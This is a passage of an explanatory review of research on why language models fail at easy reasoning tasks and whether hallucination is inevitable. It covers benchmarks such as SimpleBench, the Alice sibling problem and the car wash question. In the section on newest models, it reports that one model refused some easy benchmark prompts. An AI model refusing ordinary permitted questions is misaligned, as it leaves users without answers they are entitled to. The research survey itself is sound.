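# Why language models still fail at simple tasks, and whether hallucination is inevitable

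## The two claims and the terms they rest on

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers questions by making that prediction over and over. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on LLMs. The best models prove hard theorems and write production software, and companies have begun to give them whole tasks with little supervision. Critics make two claims against LLMs. The first is that they fail at tasks people find easy. The second is that their tendency to state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination, is built into them and nobody can remove it.

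Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, tested the first claim with a quiz of thirty questions, one of which asks how to measure out four gallons of water with jugs that hold three, five and four. They did not formally define "easy" and used their own judgement of what an average adult would get right. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made the same claim about later models, which did well at contest mathematics and programming but still made mistakes on simple tasks. "Easy" means something slightly different there, because the tasks include long counts and travel plans that a person would find tedious but not hard. *Absurd World* (2026) repeats the claim for tasks too small for a shortage of memory to explain the failure. An easy problem, then, is roughly one that most adults without special training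 get right, given some patience.

Writers who make the second claim usually cite Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), whose *Hallucination is Inevitable* offers a proof from the theory of computation. Later writers often state the conclusion more broadly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes hallucination to limits that "no (present) architecture, scale, or optimization can overcome". The word "present" restricts this to today's designs, which makes it a much weaker claim than one about every possible design.

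If both claims are true, language models are poorly suited to unsupervised work, because they will keep making errors in places nobody would think to check. Either problem alone would be manageable. Developers could train a model on the easy questions it was known to get wrong, or send those questions to another program, and a permanent flaw does little harm if it appears only where people expect it. Several of the papers also conclude that models need supervision. Williams and Huckle warn that it is hard to predict how and when models will fail, and want human judgement alongside them in high-stakes work. Xu and colleagues hold that no LLM should make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside help, such as a knowledge base or human control. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls for continuous human oversight because of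 the "theoretical inevitability" of hallucination. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, write specifically about agents and argue that models can neither carry out nor check tasks beyond a certain complexity.

Requiring a human check on decisions about life and death is a modest conclusion that one could defend without any theorem. The claim that agents cannot do complex work is much stronger and needs much more support.

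### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes a prompt (the text that a user supplies), software cuts it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word. In Sikka and Sikka's example, "walked" splits into "walk" and "ed". The splits need not follow anything a reader would recognise. In one model's scheme, "DEEPSEEK" becomes D, EEP, SEE and K, and the model receives these four units rather than the individual letters.

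From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again on the slightly longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a passage of n tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The program may always choose the most probable token, or it may choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it chooses at random, the same question can get different answers.

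If the text so far is "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". If it is "Adam Kalai was born on" and the training text never gave the date, the model will spread its probability over many dates, and the program will still pick one. (Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI whose work on hallucination comes up often in this debate.) The program will produce "I don't know" only if training has made that string of tokens likely enough.

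Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the text that actually occurs. They minimise the average of −log p(x) over training passages x, which is smaller when the model gives those passages higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns the overall distribution of fluent language from examples. The resulting base model is good at continuing a document, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because a list of exam problems is also a likely continuation.

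Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also use post-training to make the model follow instructions and to reduce false statements. Because post-training rewards particular kinds of answer rather than just a match with the training text, a result about base models may not hold for the products people use.

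A reasoning model is a language model whose post-training leads it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows one such model, DeepSeek-R1, spelling out a word letter by letter before counting the letters. The model generates these steps one token at a time, as it does any other text. It predicts each token from the text before it, so it can use partial results it has already written, although the steps may be wrong.

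An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task, often with tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle then repeats. Sikka and Sikka list booking travel, making payments, filing tax documents and managing industrial equipment among the uses that companies are considering. In a chat, a person reads a false sentence before anything is done about it, but an agent may act on the error, for example by making a payment, before anyone sees it. However, the tools and checks around the model can supply facts and computations that it lacks, so a limit on the model does not necessarily limit the agent.

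### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is, and a proof about one kind of error may have little bearing on another. The plainest definition, and the default when a paper gives no other, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, but each reads like something a knowledgeable person might write.

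Xu and colleagues use "hallucination" for any wrong output, however plausible or confident it is. They imagine a world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a ground-truth function f. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many training examples it has seen, its output differs from f(s) on at least one input s. One of their sample questions asks for the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11. The correct output is 101, so a model that wrote 110 or gibberish would be hallucinating. Everyday usage applies the word to a single answer, but this definition applies it to a model as a whole, and one wrong output across infinitely many inputs is enough.

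Sikka and Sikka use the term still more broadly. They count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the task needs more computation than the model performs, because the model did not really carry out the task.

Hallucinations are also classified by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. In Cossio's example, an article states that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of it states that the agency rejected the vaccine. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the article. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, and catching it requires other sources. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, one model answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Both the title and the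 year were wrong, since the dissertation dates from 2001. Xu and colleagues report an older usage that counts as extrinsic anything a reader cannot verify from the input. Under that definition, a summary that added a true fact from elsewhere would contain a hallucination.

The choice of definition also determines how much the errors covered by the two claims overlap. A model that miscounts the letters of a word in the prompt has failed an easy problem, and Kalai and colleagues would classify its error as an intrinsic hallucination. A model that proposes a needlessly long way to measure four gallons has also failed an easy problem, but every statement in its answer may be true.

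Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more information. A model that lacks the answer to a question can therefore avoid giving a false one. OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into correct answers, errors and abstentions. A developer can lower the share of errors by increasing the share of correct answers or the share of abstentions. A model that always abstains is useless, even though it makes no errors.

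The broadest definition of hallucination, from Xu and colleagues, is unclear about abstention. Read literally, it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives some other output. Yet in discussing their result, they allow that a model that never answers never hallucinates. This second reading is more sensible, and under it their result applies only to models that at some point answer a question outside their training data.

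### Four readings of "inevitable"

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean any of four things:

- **(a)** Every model errs on some possible question.
- **(b)** Base models err at a positive rate on certain facts.
- **(c)** Deployed systems will always err often enough to matter.
- **(d)** Nobody can make models abstain when they are unsure.

Xu and colleagues set out to prove reading (a). It covers every model that a computer can run, but this generality also makes it a weak claim. "Some possible question" might be one that no person would ever ask, and (a) gives no error rate.

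Reading (b) goes back to Kalai and Vempala. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does give a rate, but only for "arbitrary" facts, such as a stranger's birthday, whose truth nobody could work out from the training data. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but post-training may not preserve it, so Kalai and colleagues head one passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

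They reject (d) with the example of a program that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, which refutes (d) logically, but it is nothing like a general assistant, so the practical difficulty remains. A useful model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, and its developers have to want it to decline the latter even when a guess might score better. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because of the way developers train and score them, not because of a flaw that every LLM must have.

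Much of the public argument fails to distinguish these readings. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, and that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. These statements are compatible because abstaining on an unanswerable question lowers accuracy without adding a falsehood. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* took the research behind that announcement to show that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable". But according to its title, a solution exists and would ruin the product. That is an argument for (c), and it assumes that (d) is false. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the same research and tells students that fact-checking is essential because hallucinations are inevitable, even if they become rarer. This advice would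 be sound even if hallucinations were merely common.

The case against trusting agents depends on (c), which does not follow from (a) or (b) alone. Someone who starts from (a) must add that the troublesome questions turn up in real work. Someone who starts from (b) must add that the errors survive post-training and that tools such as web search do not catch them. Both must also define "enough to matter", which depends on the job. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. An error rate that is tolerable in a brainstorming session may be unacceptable in a payment system, so (c) can be true for one use and false for another.

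## What the tests of easy problems found

Most of the well-known evidence that language models fail at easy tasks dates from 2024. Williams and Huckle gave their quiz to seven models between 14 and 28 April of that year. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 38%, while the 14 people who had taken the quiz online averaged 86%. Later tests used more questions and asked each one several times, and one of these tests covers models from the autumn of 2026. The gap between models and people has narrowed greatly since 2024, and on some tests it has closed.

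### A quiz of thirty questions

Twelve of the thirty questions are versions of well-known riddles, made easier by a changed detail. Seven are about spatial arrangement, such as whether Edinburgh is to the left or the right of someone in London who is facing west. The rest cover relationships (three), the use of language (three), popular science (three) and counting (two). Williams and Huckle set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. This should make a model give the same answer every time, but they noticed that answers still varied a little.

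Some of the errors were elementary. GPT-4 Turbo placed Edinburgh to the left of the Londoner facing west and explained that Edinburgh lies to the north. Another question asks which is heaviest out of three pounds of air, two pounds of bricks, and one pound each of water and feathers. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bricks.

The authors marked the answers themselves on a six-step scale:

| Mark | What the response contains |
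|---|---|
| 100% | Only the correct answer, with sound reasoning |
| 80% | Only the correct answer, with some logical inconsistencies |
| 60% | Only the correct answer, but with wrong reasoning |
| 40% | A wrong answer somewhere, but also a correct answer or correct reasoning |
| 20% | A wrong answer, but enough help for a reader to reach the correct one |
| 0% | A wrong answer, or too little useful information |

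GPT-4 Turbo's average of 38% is therefore not the share of questions it answered correctly. Its marks add up to about 1,140 out of a possible 3,000. It could have reached that total with nineteen correct answers that all rested on bad reasoning (19 × 60), or without any response that gave only the correct answer (27 × 40 + 3 × 20). Mistral Large earned one of its 40% marks on a question about finding the fastest of six horses. It proposed heats of three, then added that on a large enough track all six could race at once, which is the intended answer.

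| Model | Average mark, April 2024 | 95% confidence interval | After clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 23–55% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 21–52% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 15–45% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 28% | 15–42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 14–43% | 47% |
| Mistral 8x22B | 20% | 7–34% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16% | 6–29% | 17% |

The intervals are wide because the test has only thirty questions. Even the best and worst models' intervals overlap, so the exact order of the models means little. The gap between the models and the human average is more reliable, since no model's interval reaches above 55%.

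The last column comes from a second experiment. Each model first asked clarifying questions, received answers to them, and then tried the original question. The average over the seven models rose from about 28% to 39%, a relative gain of 40.7%. Williams and Huckle report that 71 answers improved, 128 stayed the same and 16 got worse. (These counts add up to 215, although seven models and thirty questions give only 210 answers.)

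Extra information helped five of the seven models substantially and the two Gemini models hardly at all. A person who replies to a clarifying question can easily give away the detail that the model missed, for example that the track has room for six horses, so the gains don't prove that the models had the ability all along and had only misread the questions. The experiment had no comparison group in which models received the same information without asking for it, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the asking.

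### How the choice of questions affects the score

The quiz included only questions that at least one of the models failed. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but the results can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the questions that every model got right are missing. Even if models failed only one easy question in a hundred, a researcher who tried several thousand and kept the failures could still produce a quiz on which the models did terribly. Williams and Huckle also asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest puzzles that might trip it up, and found one of their questions this way, an altered version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle.

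They had no comparable filter to ensure that people found the questions easy, and a few of the questions are doubtful choices. One, which many adults would get wrong, is about someone who walks to a friend's house at 3 mph and wants to run back fast enough to double their average speed for the whole trip. No speed is fast enough, because a round trip at an average of 6 mph would take as long as the walk there already took.

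Another item is to write a sentence using no words that appear in the Bible. Mistral Large's sentence contained "in" and "the", so it failed under any English translation. Still, few adults could be sure their own sentence was correct without looking up every word, and the right answer depends on the translation.

The horse question is ambiguous in a different way, because it does not say how many horses can run at once. Familiar puzzles of this kind set a limit, so assuming one is partly excusable. But the ambiguity doesn't excuse everything the models wrote. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote explicitly that the six horses could not all race together. Claude 3 Opus raced the winners of two heats against each other and then called the winner of that race the second-fastest horse.

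Ambiguity in the questions may have lowered the models' scores somewhat, but it cannot explain a gap of nearly fifty points, and the questions about the weights and the direction of Edinburgh were not ambiguous. The quiz is good evidence that the leading models of April 2024 made mistakes on easy questions that most people would not make, but it doesn't reliably show how common such mistakes were.

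It is also out of date. A high score on the same thirty questions today would not prove much either, because they have been public for more than two years and developers may have trained models on them. Williams and Huckle foresaw this problem. A test that can generate new versions of its questions is less vulnerable to it.

### The same problem with different numbers

One relationship question in the quiz is about Sally, who has three brothers. Each brother has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two. GPT-4 Turbo answered two. It correctly explained that each brother's sisters were "Sally and another sister", but then counted three girls in the family.

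A single error like this could be chance. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly on a very similar problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If all the children share the same parents, the answer is M + 1, since the brother's sisters are Alice's sisters plus Alice. The researchers combined four pairs of values for N and M, none above seven, with three sets of instructions, and gave each model at least thirty attempts at every combination.

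Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and some, such as Command R+, were never right. GPT-4o did best with 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43%. Accuracy also depended on the numbers in the problem. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters, even though the second version is no harder. When the researchers added the sentence "Alice is female", which the pronoun "she" had already made clear, average scores rose, but accuracy still varied widely between number pairs.

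Perhaps the models had trouble with something more basic, such as reading the numbers or working out who is related to whom. To check this, the researchers kept the description of the family and changed only the question:

- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Most models, including models that never solved the original problem, got nearly all of these right whatever numbers were used. They could evidently parse the text, add small numbers, keep track of Alice being a girl and handle simple family relations. The question about the total number of girls is especially informative because it has the same answer as the original and needs the same sum. The models failed when they had to work from the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters.

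Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have a severe and general deficit in reasoning. The controls support only the narrower claim that the models were unreliable at one step. The swings in accuracy are better evidence for the broad conclusion. A model that had learned the rule "take the number of sisters and add one" should do about equally well with any small numbers, and these models did not. The researchers also found similar swings on other problems, including some not about families. They do not claim that the models can't reason at all, since the better models' correct answers mostly came with correct reasoning.

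The wrong answers often came with confident explanations. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces one for the question about Alice's four sisters and one brother. The model, which had been instructed to double-check its work, wrote that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, answered four, and added that it had double-checked the logic and found no mistakes. Taking the most common answer from many attempts would not have fixed these errors, because on the harder number pairs the most common answer was wrong.

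Nezhurina and colleagues found the same swings in accuracy in early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled reasoning models, which learn from reasoning that a stronger model has written out. These did much better on average than models without such training, but their accuracy still fluctuated when only the details of a problem changed. The leading companies' reasoning models scored much higher than the openly available ones. Alice scores for late-2026 models are hard to find, so the best evidence on whether current models have the same weakness comes from a newer test with different questions.

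### Comparing models with people

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* has a title that was clearly true in 2024 but is now doubtful. According to the *SimpleBench* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. They cover space and time, social situations and trick wording, and the test's designers meant them to be fairly easy for people and hard for the models of the day. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. Random guessing would score about 17%.

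The standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". That is a small hint, because many trick questions require noticing that a literal or mathematical answer makes no sense in the situation described.

Scores on SimpleBench rose quickly. On its leaderboard from late 2025, GPT-4 Turbo, the best model on Williams and Huckle's quiz, had 25.1%, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 17.8%, hardly better than guessing. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview reached 41.7%, GPT-5 reached 56.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 76.4%. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%. People had scored 83.7%, which was still higher than any model's score.

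That changed before the end of the summer. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), published by the maker of a web browser, gives the leaderboard as of 8 September. Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra had 83.6%. The list has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

The human baseline is too imprecise to establish that models overtook people at everyday reasoning between June and September 2026. It comes from nine people who answered 25 randomly chosen questions each, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if those nine people were typical, chance could move their average by roughly five percentage points in either direction. That margin is much smaller than o1-preview's deficit of 42 points, but larger than Claude Fable 5's deficit of 1.8 points and Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points.

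With about one human answer per question, nobody can tell which questions people find hard. People may have got some of the 16% wrong through carelessness and others because the answer is debatable. If many answers are debatable, even a perfect reasoner would not score 100%, and differences near the top of the leaderboard mean less than they seem to. The same uncertainty applies to Williams and Huckle's quiz, which had 14 volunteers.

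### What the newest models still miss

In November 2026, researchers at Google addressed several of these problems in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family need the same skill but differ in names, order or layout, much as the Alice problems differ in their numbers. More than half of the prompts include a picture. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and in another it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Every model tried every prompt six times, without search or other tools.

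These questions were also selected for failure, since each had to be answered wrongly by at least one of up to seven older models when it was written. But 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their low scores are not simply the result of choosing questions they had already got wrong. The scores still do not show how often a model fails on ordinary requests.

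The human comparison is much more careful than in the earlier tests. Four people attempted the original question from each of 315 candidate families, using only pen and paper, and were right 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then dropped a family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its original question, and also removed other families that were unclear. On the remaining 136 questions, people were right 90.8% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same answers to select the questions.

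| | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family | All 16 right: maths and symbols | All 16 right: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

On a single try, all three models were right more often than the people, even though the researchers had chosen the questions because people could solve them and models had trouble. This is a large improvement since 2024. The models did much worse on a stricter measure, which requires them to get all four prompts in a family right four times each. All three could solve at least one prompt in every family, so they seldom lacked the skill entirely, but they did not always apply it.

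Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen tries right in 80.5% of families. With the same single-try accuracy and randomly distributed errors, it would have done so in only about 49%, so its errors were concentrated on certain prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model missed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Nobody gave people sixteen tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' all-sixteen scores, but people who are right 91% of the time would presumably get some tries wrong too.

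Written-out reasoning explains much of the improvement on text. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its score for getting all sixteen tries right on maths and symbol tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On vision tasks it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, scored 44.7% across all the families at high effort and 8.0% with no reasoning. Even a recent study may therefore not describe current models at their best. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) concludes that models respond to how problems look rather than to what they require, but it tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched off.

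About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) or by miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors that the researchers identified in carrying out simple text procedures, a kind of error that was common in 2024. In another 8% of wrong answers, a model solved a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. This older weakness is now less common but persists. A few of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were refusals (0.6% of tries) or cases where it ran out of space, rather than errors of reasoning or perception. Counting those tries as correct would raise its score on the stricter measure from 73.7% to 76.9%.

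### Uneven ability

The evidence suggests that a language model's failure at a simple task is not a reliable sign that it will struggle with harder ones, as it usually is with people. A student who cannot add fractions, for example, will probably struggle with algebra, because algebra builds on fractions. The results of the tests of easy problems would be alarming if the same were true of language models.

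Kelly and colleagues compared the difficulty rankings of 19 kinds of task for people and for models. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed orders, so tasks that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models were especially weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, and the researchers wrote all of them to trip models, so the results can be used to compare the order of difficulty but not the size of the differences.

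Ability is uneven even within one kind of task. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on just one and solved the other three on every try. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. That prompt accounted for 78 failed tries and the other three for 11 combined, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic.

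The pattern was also visible in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 95.0% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, but averaged 35% on Williams and Huckle's quiz. The contrast was more extreme by November 2026, when Kelly and colleagues mentioned AI-assisted proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations alongside the miscounted mugs. A miss on an easy question is a real error and matters to anyone who needs the answer, but it does not predict failure on hard questions, and success on hard questions does not rule it out.

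## How a familiar pattern overrides the question asked

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a swap. The contestant should swap, because the first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right and the host's action doesn't change that. The other closed door therefore has the prize with probability 2/3.

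Williams and Huckle's 2024 quiz included a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the host offers the swap without opening any door. Each door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, so swapping gains nothing. Claude 3 Opus still recommended swapping, which is the correct answer to the standard problem.

The error probably comes from the training text, where the many discussions of the Monty Hall problem nearly always advise swapping. A question with three doors, a host and an offer looks like the start of one of those discussions, so a model trained to continue text gives "swap" a high probability. The host never opens a door, which should reverse the answer, but the model probably gives this small difference too little weight because the rest of the question matches.

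A surface cue is a feature of the wording that usually goes with a certain answer. The text of the altered Monty Hall puzzle contains everything a careful reader needs. Other questions leave out the deciding fact, called an unstated constraint, and the reader has to supply it from general knowledge. The best-known example is about a dirty car.

### The car wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the car wash question to a Mastodon user who told four chatbots in February 2026 that he wanted to wash his car, then added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The short distance is a surface cue that usually goes with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash, a constraint the user left unstated.

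Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, then asked 53 models the question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose "drive" on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were never right. In total, 106 of the 530 answers were correct, or 20%.

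Opper has a commercial interest in the subject, and its article later promotes the company's tools for supplying models with context. But Opper published the data from every run, and the test is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

Nearly all the wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. A few came closer, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which included the possibility that the user would need to drive the car into an automatic wash but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5's answer recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

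Some of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first run because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten, and its correct answers explained clearly that the car had to be there, so it could evidently produce the right reasoning, but not reliably.

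### How distance and goal affect the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first released in March and later revised, measured how much each part of the question contributes to the answer. They used seven models that anyone can download, because they needed the exact probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. After a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres, they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE:

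s = log p(WALK | question) − log p(DRIVE | question)

A positive score means the model favours walking, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Qwen3.5-27B's score of +2.2 means it rated WALK about nine times as likely as DRIVE, and Qwen3-4B's score of +13.8 means a ratio of about a million. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six.

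The researchers then altered the distance or the goal and recorded how far the score moved. They did this in three ways:

| Change | Distance ("just 100m away from my home") | Goal ("get my car washed") |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | a blank | a blank |
| Make vaguer | "not far from my home" | "take care of something" |
| Reverse | "100km away from my home" | "buy a coffee" |

Changing the distance had the larger effect in 20 of the 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three kinds of change. The paper's first version reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal, but those figures come from the "reverse" row, where the distance grows a thousandfold. With the vaguer phrases, the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 18.7. The ratios can support only a ranking of the two influences, and the revised paper uses them only for that.

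In a further experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A sensible person walks to a nearby coffee shop and drives to a distant one, but always drives to the car wash, so a sound reasoner's scores for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance.

| Model | Score at 100 m (car wash) | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash | Same for the coffee shop |
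|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | never, up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m |

In every model, the car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two. The car wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average, so the goal did make driving more likely. The goal should have made distance irrelevant, but its effect was only added to that of distance. Models still favoured walking when the car wash was close enough, except for GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving at every distance. Even GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving more strongly when the car wash was farther away.

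Questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar curves. The tyre question is a poor test, though, because its correct answer is to drive to the shop on a flat tyre, and elsewhere the same paper gives driving on a flat as an example of something one can't do.

The models answered without writing out any reasoning first, so these scores measure their immediate answers. The format of the question also matters, since GPT-OSS-120B was right in all six phrasings here but in only one of Opper's ten runs. The experiment shows how answers depend on the wording, but not what happens inside the model to produce them.

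### Other hidden requirements

Models also make this kind of error on questions unrelated to car washes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests four Claude and four GPT models on 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category built around a different trap. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or phone the provider.

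| Category | Average over eight models |
|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint (the rental car) | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point (something can't be seen from where the observer is) | 40.0% |
| Semantic scope trick | 50.0% |
| Default assumption (such as taking a surgeon to be a man) | 51.7% |
| Pragmatic or social intent | 56.7% |
| State or identity tracking | 80.0% |
| Counting illusion | 81.7% |
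| Growth over time (such as lily pads that double in number) | 95.0% |

GPT-4o got none of the rental-car questions right. Tang suggests that the models did well on the growth questions because their training text contains many classic doubling puzzles. In that category, following the familiar pattern gives the correct answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (written-out reasoning) had the best overall score, 80.3%. GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the failures don't depend on quirks of English phrasing.

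The category results are less precise than they look. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 answers per model, which is three runs for each of the 100 questions. At three runs each, a category of five questions has only 15 answers per model. Tang also warns of "overthinking" because extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 26.7 percentage points, a difference of four answers. Tang didn't test people, so the statement that any child could answer the hardest questions is a guess.

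*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a larger set of 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Numbers and practical details make each request look like an ordinary planning problem. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and does not produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. Requests with more irrelevant numbers had lower pass rates. The set includes only tasks that a strong model had failed, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

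Many failed answers pointed out the problem but supplied the plan anyway. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers and passed only 27.1% of the time. (The paper's higher figure of 86.2% excludes answers that pointed out the problem and refused.) When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked directly about the fact at issue, without the surrounding task, more than 90% of the new answers were correct.

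They conclude from this that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. The evidence is good for the cases tested, but these are the easiest for the theory to explain, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The experiment did not cover answers that never mentioned the problem, and missing knowledge could explain some of those.

### Driving when there is no need

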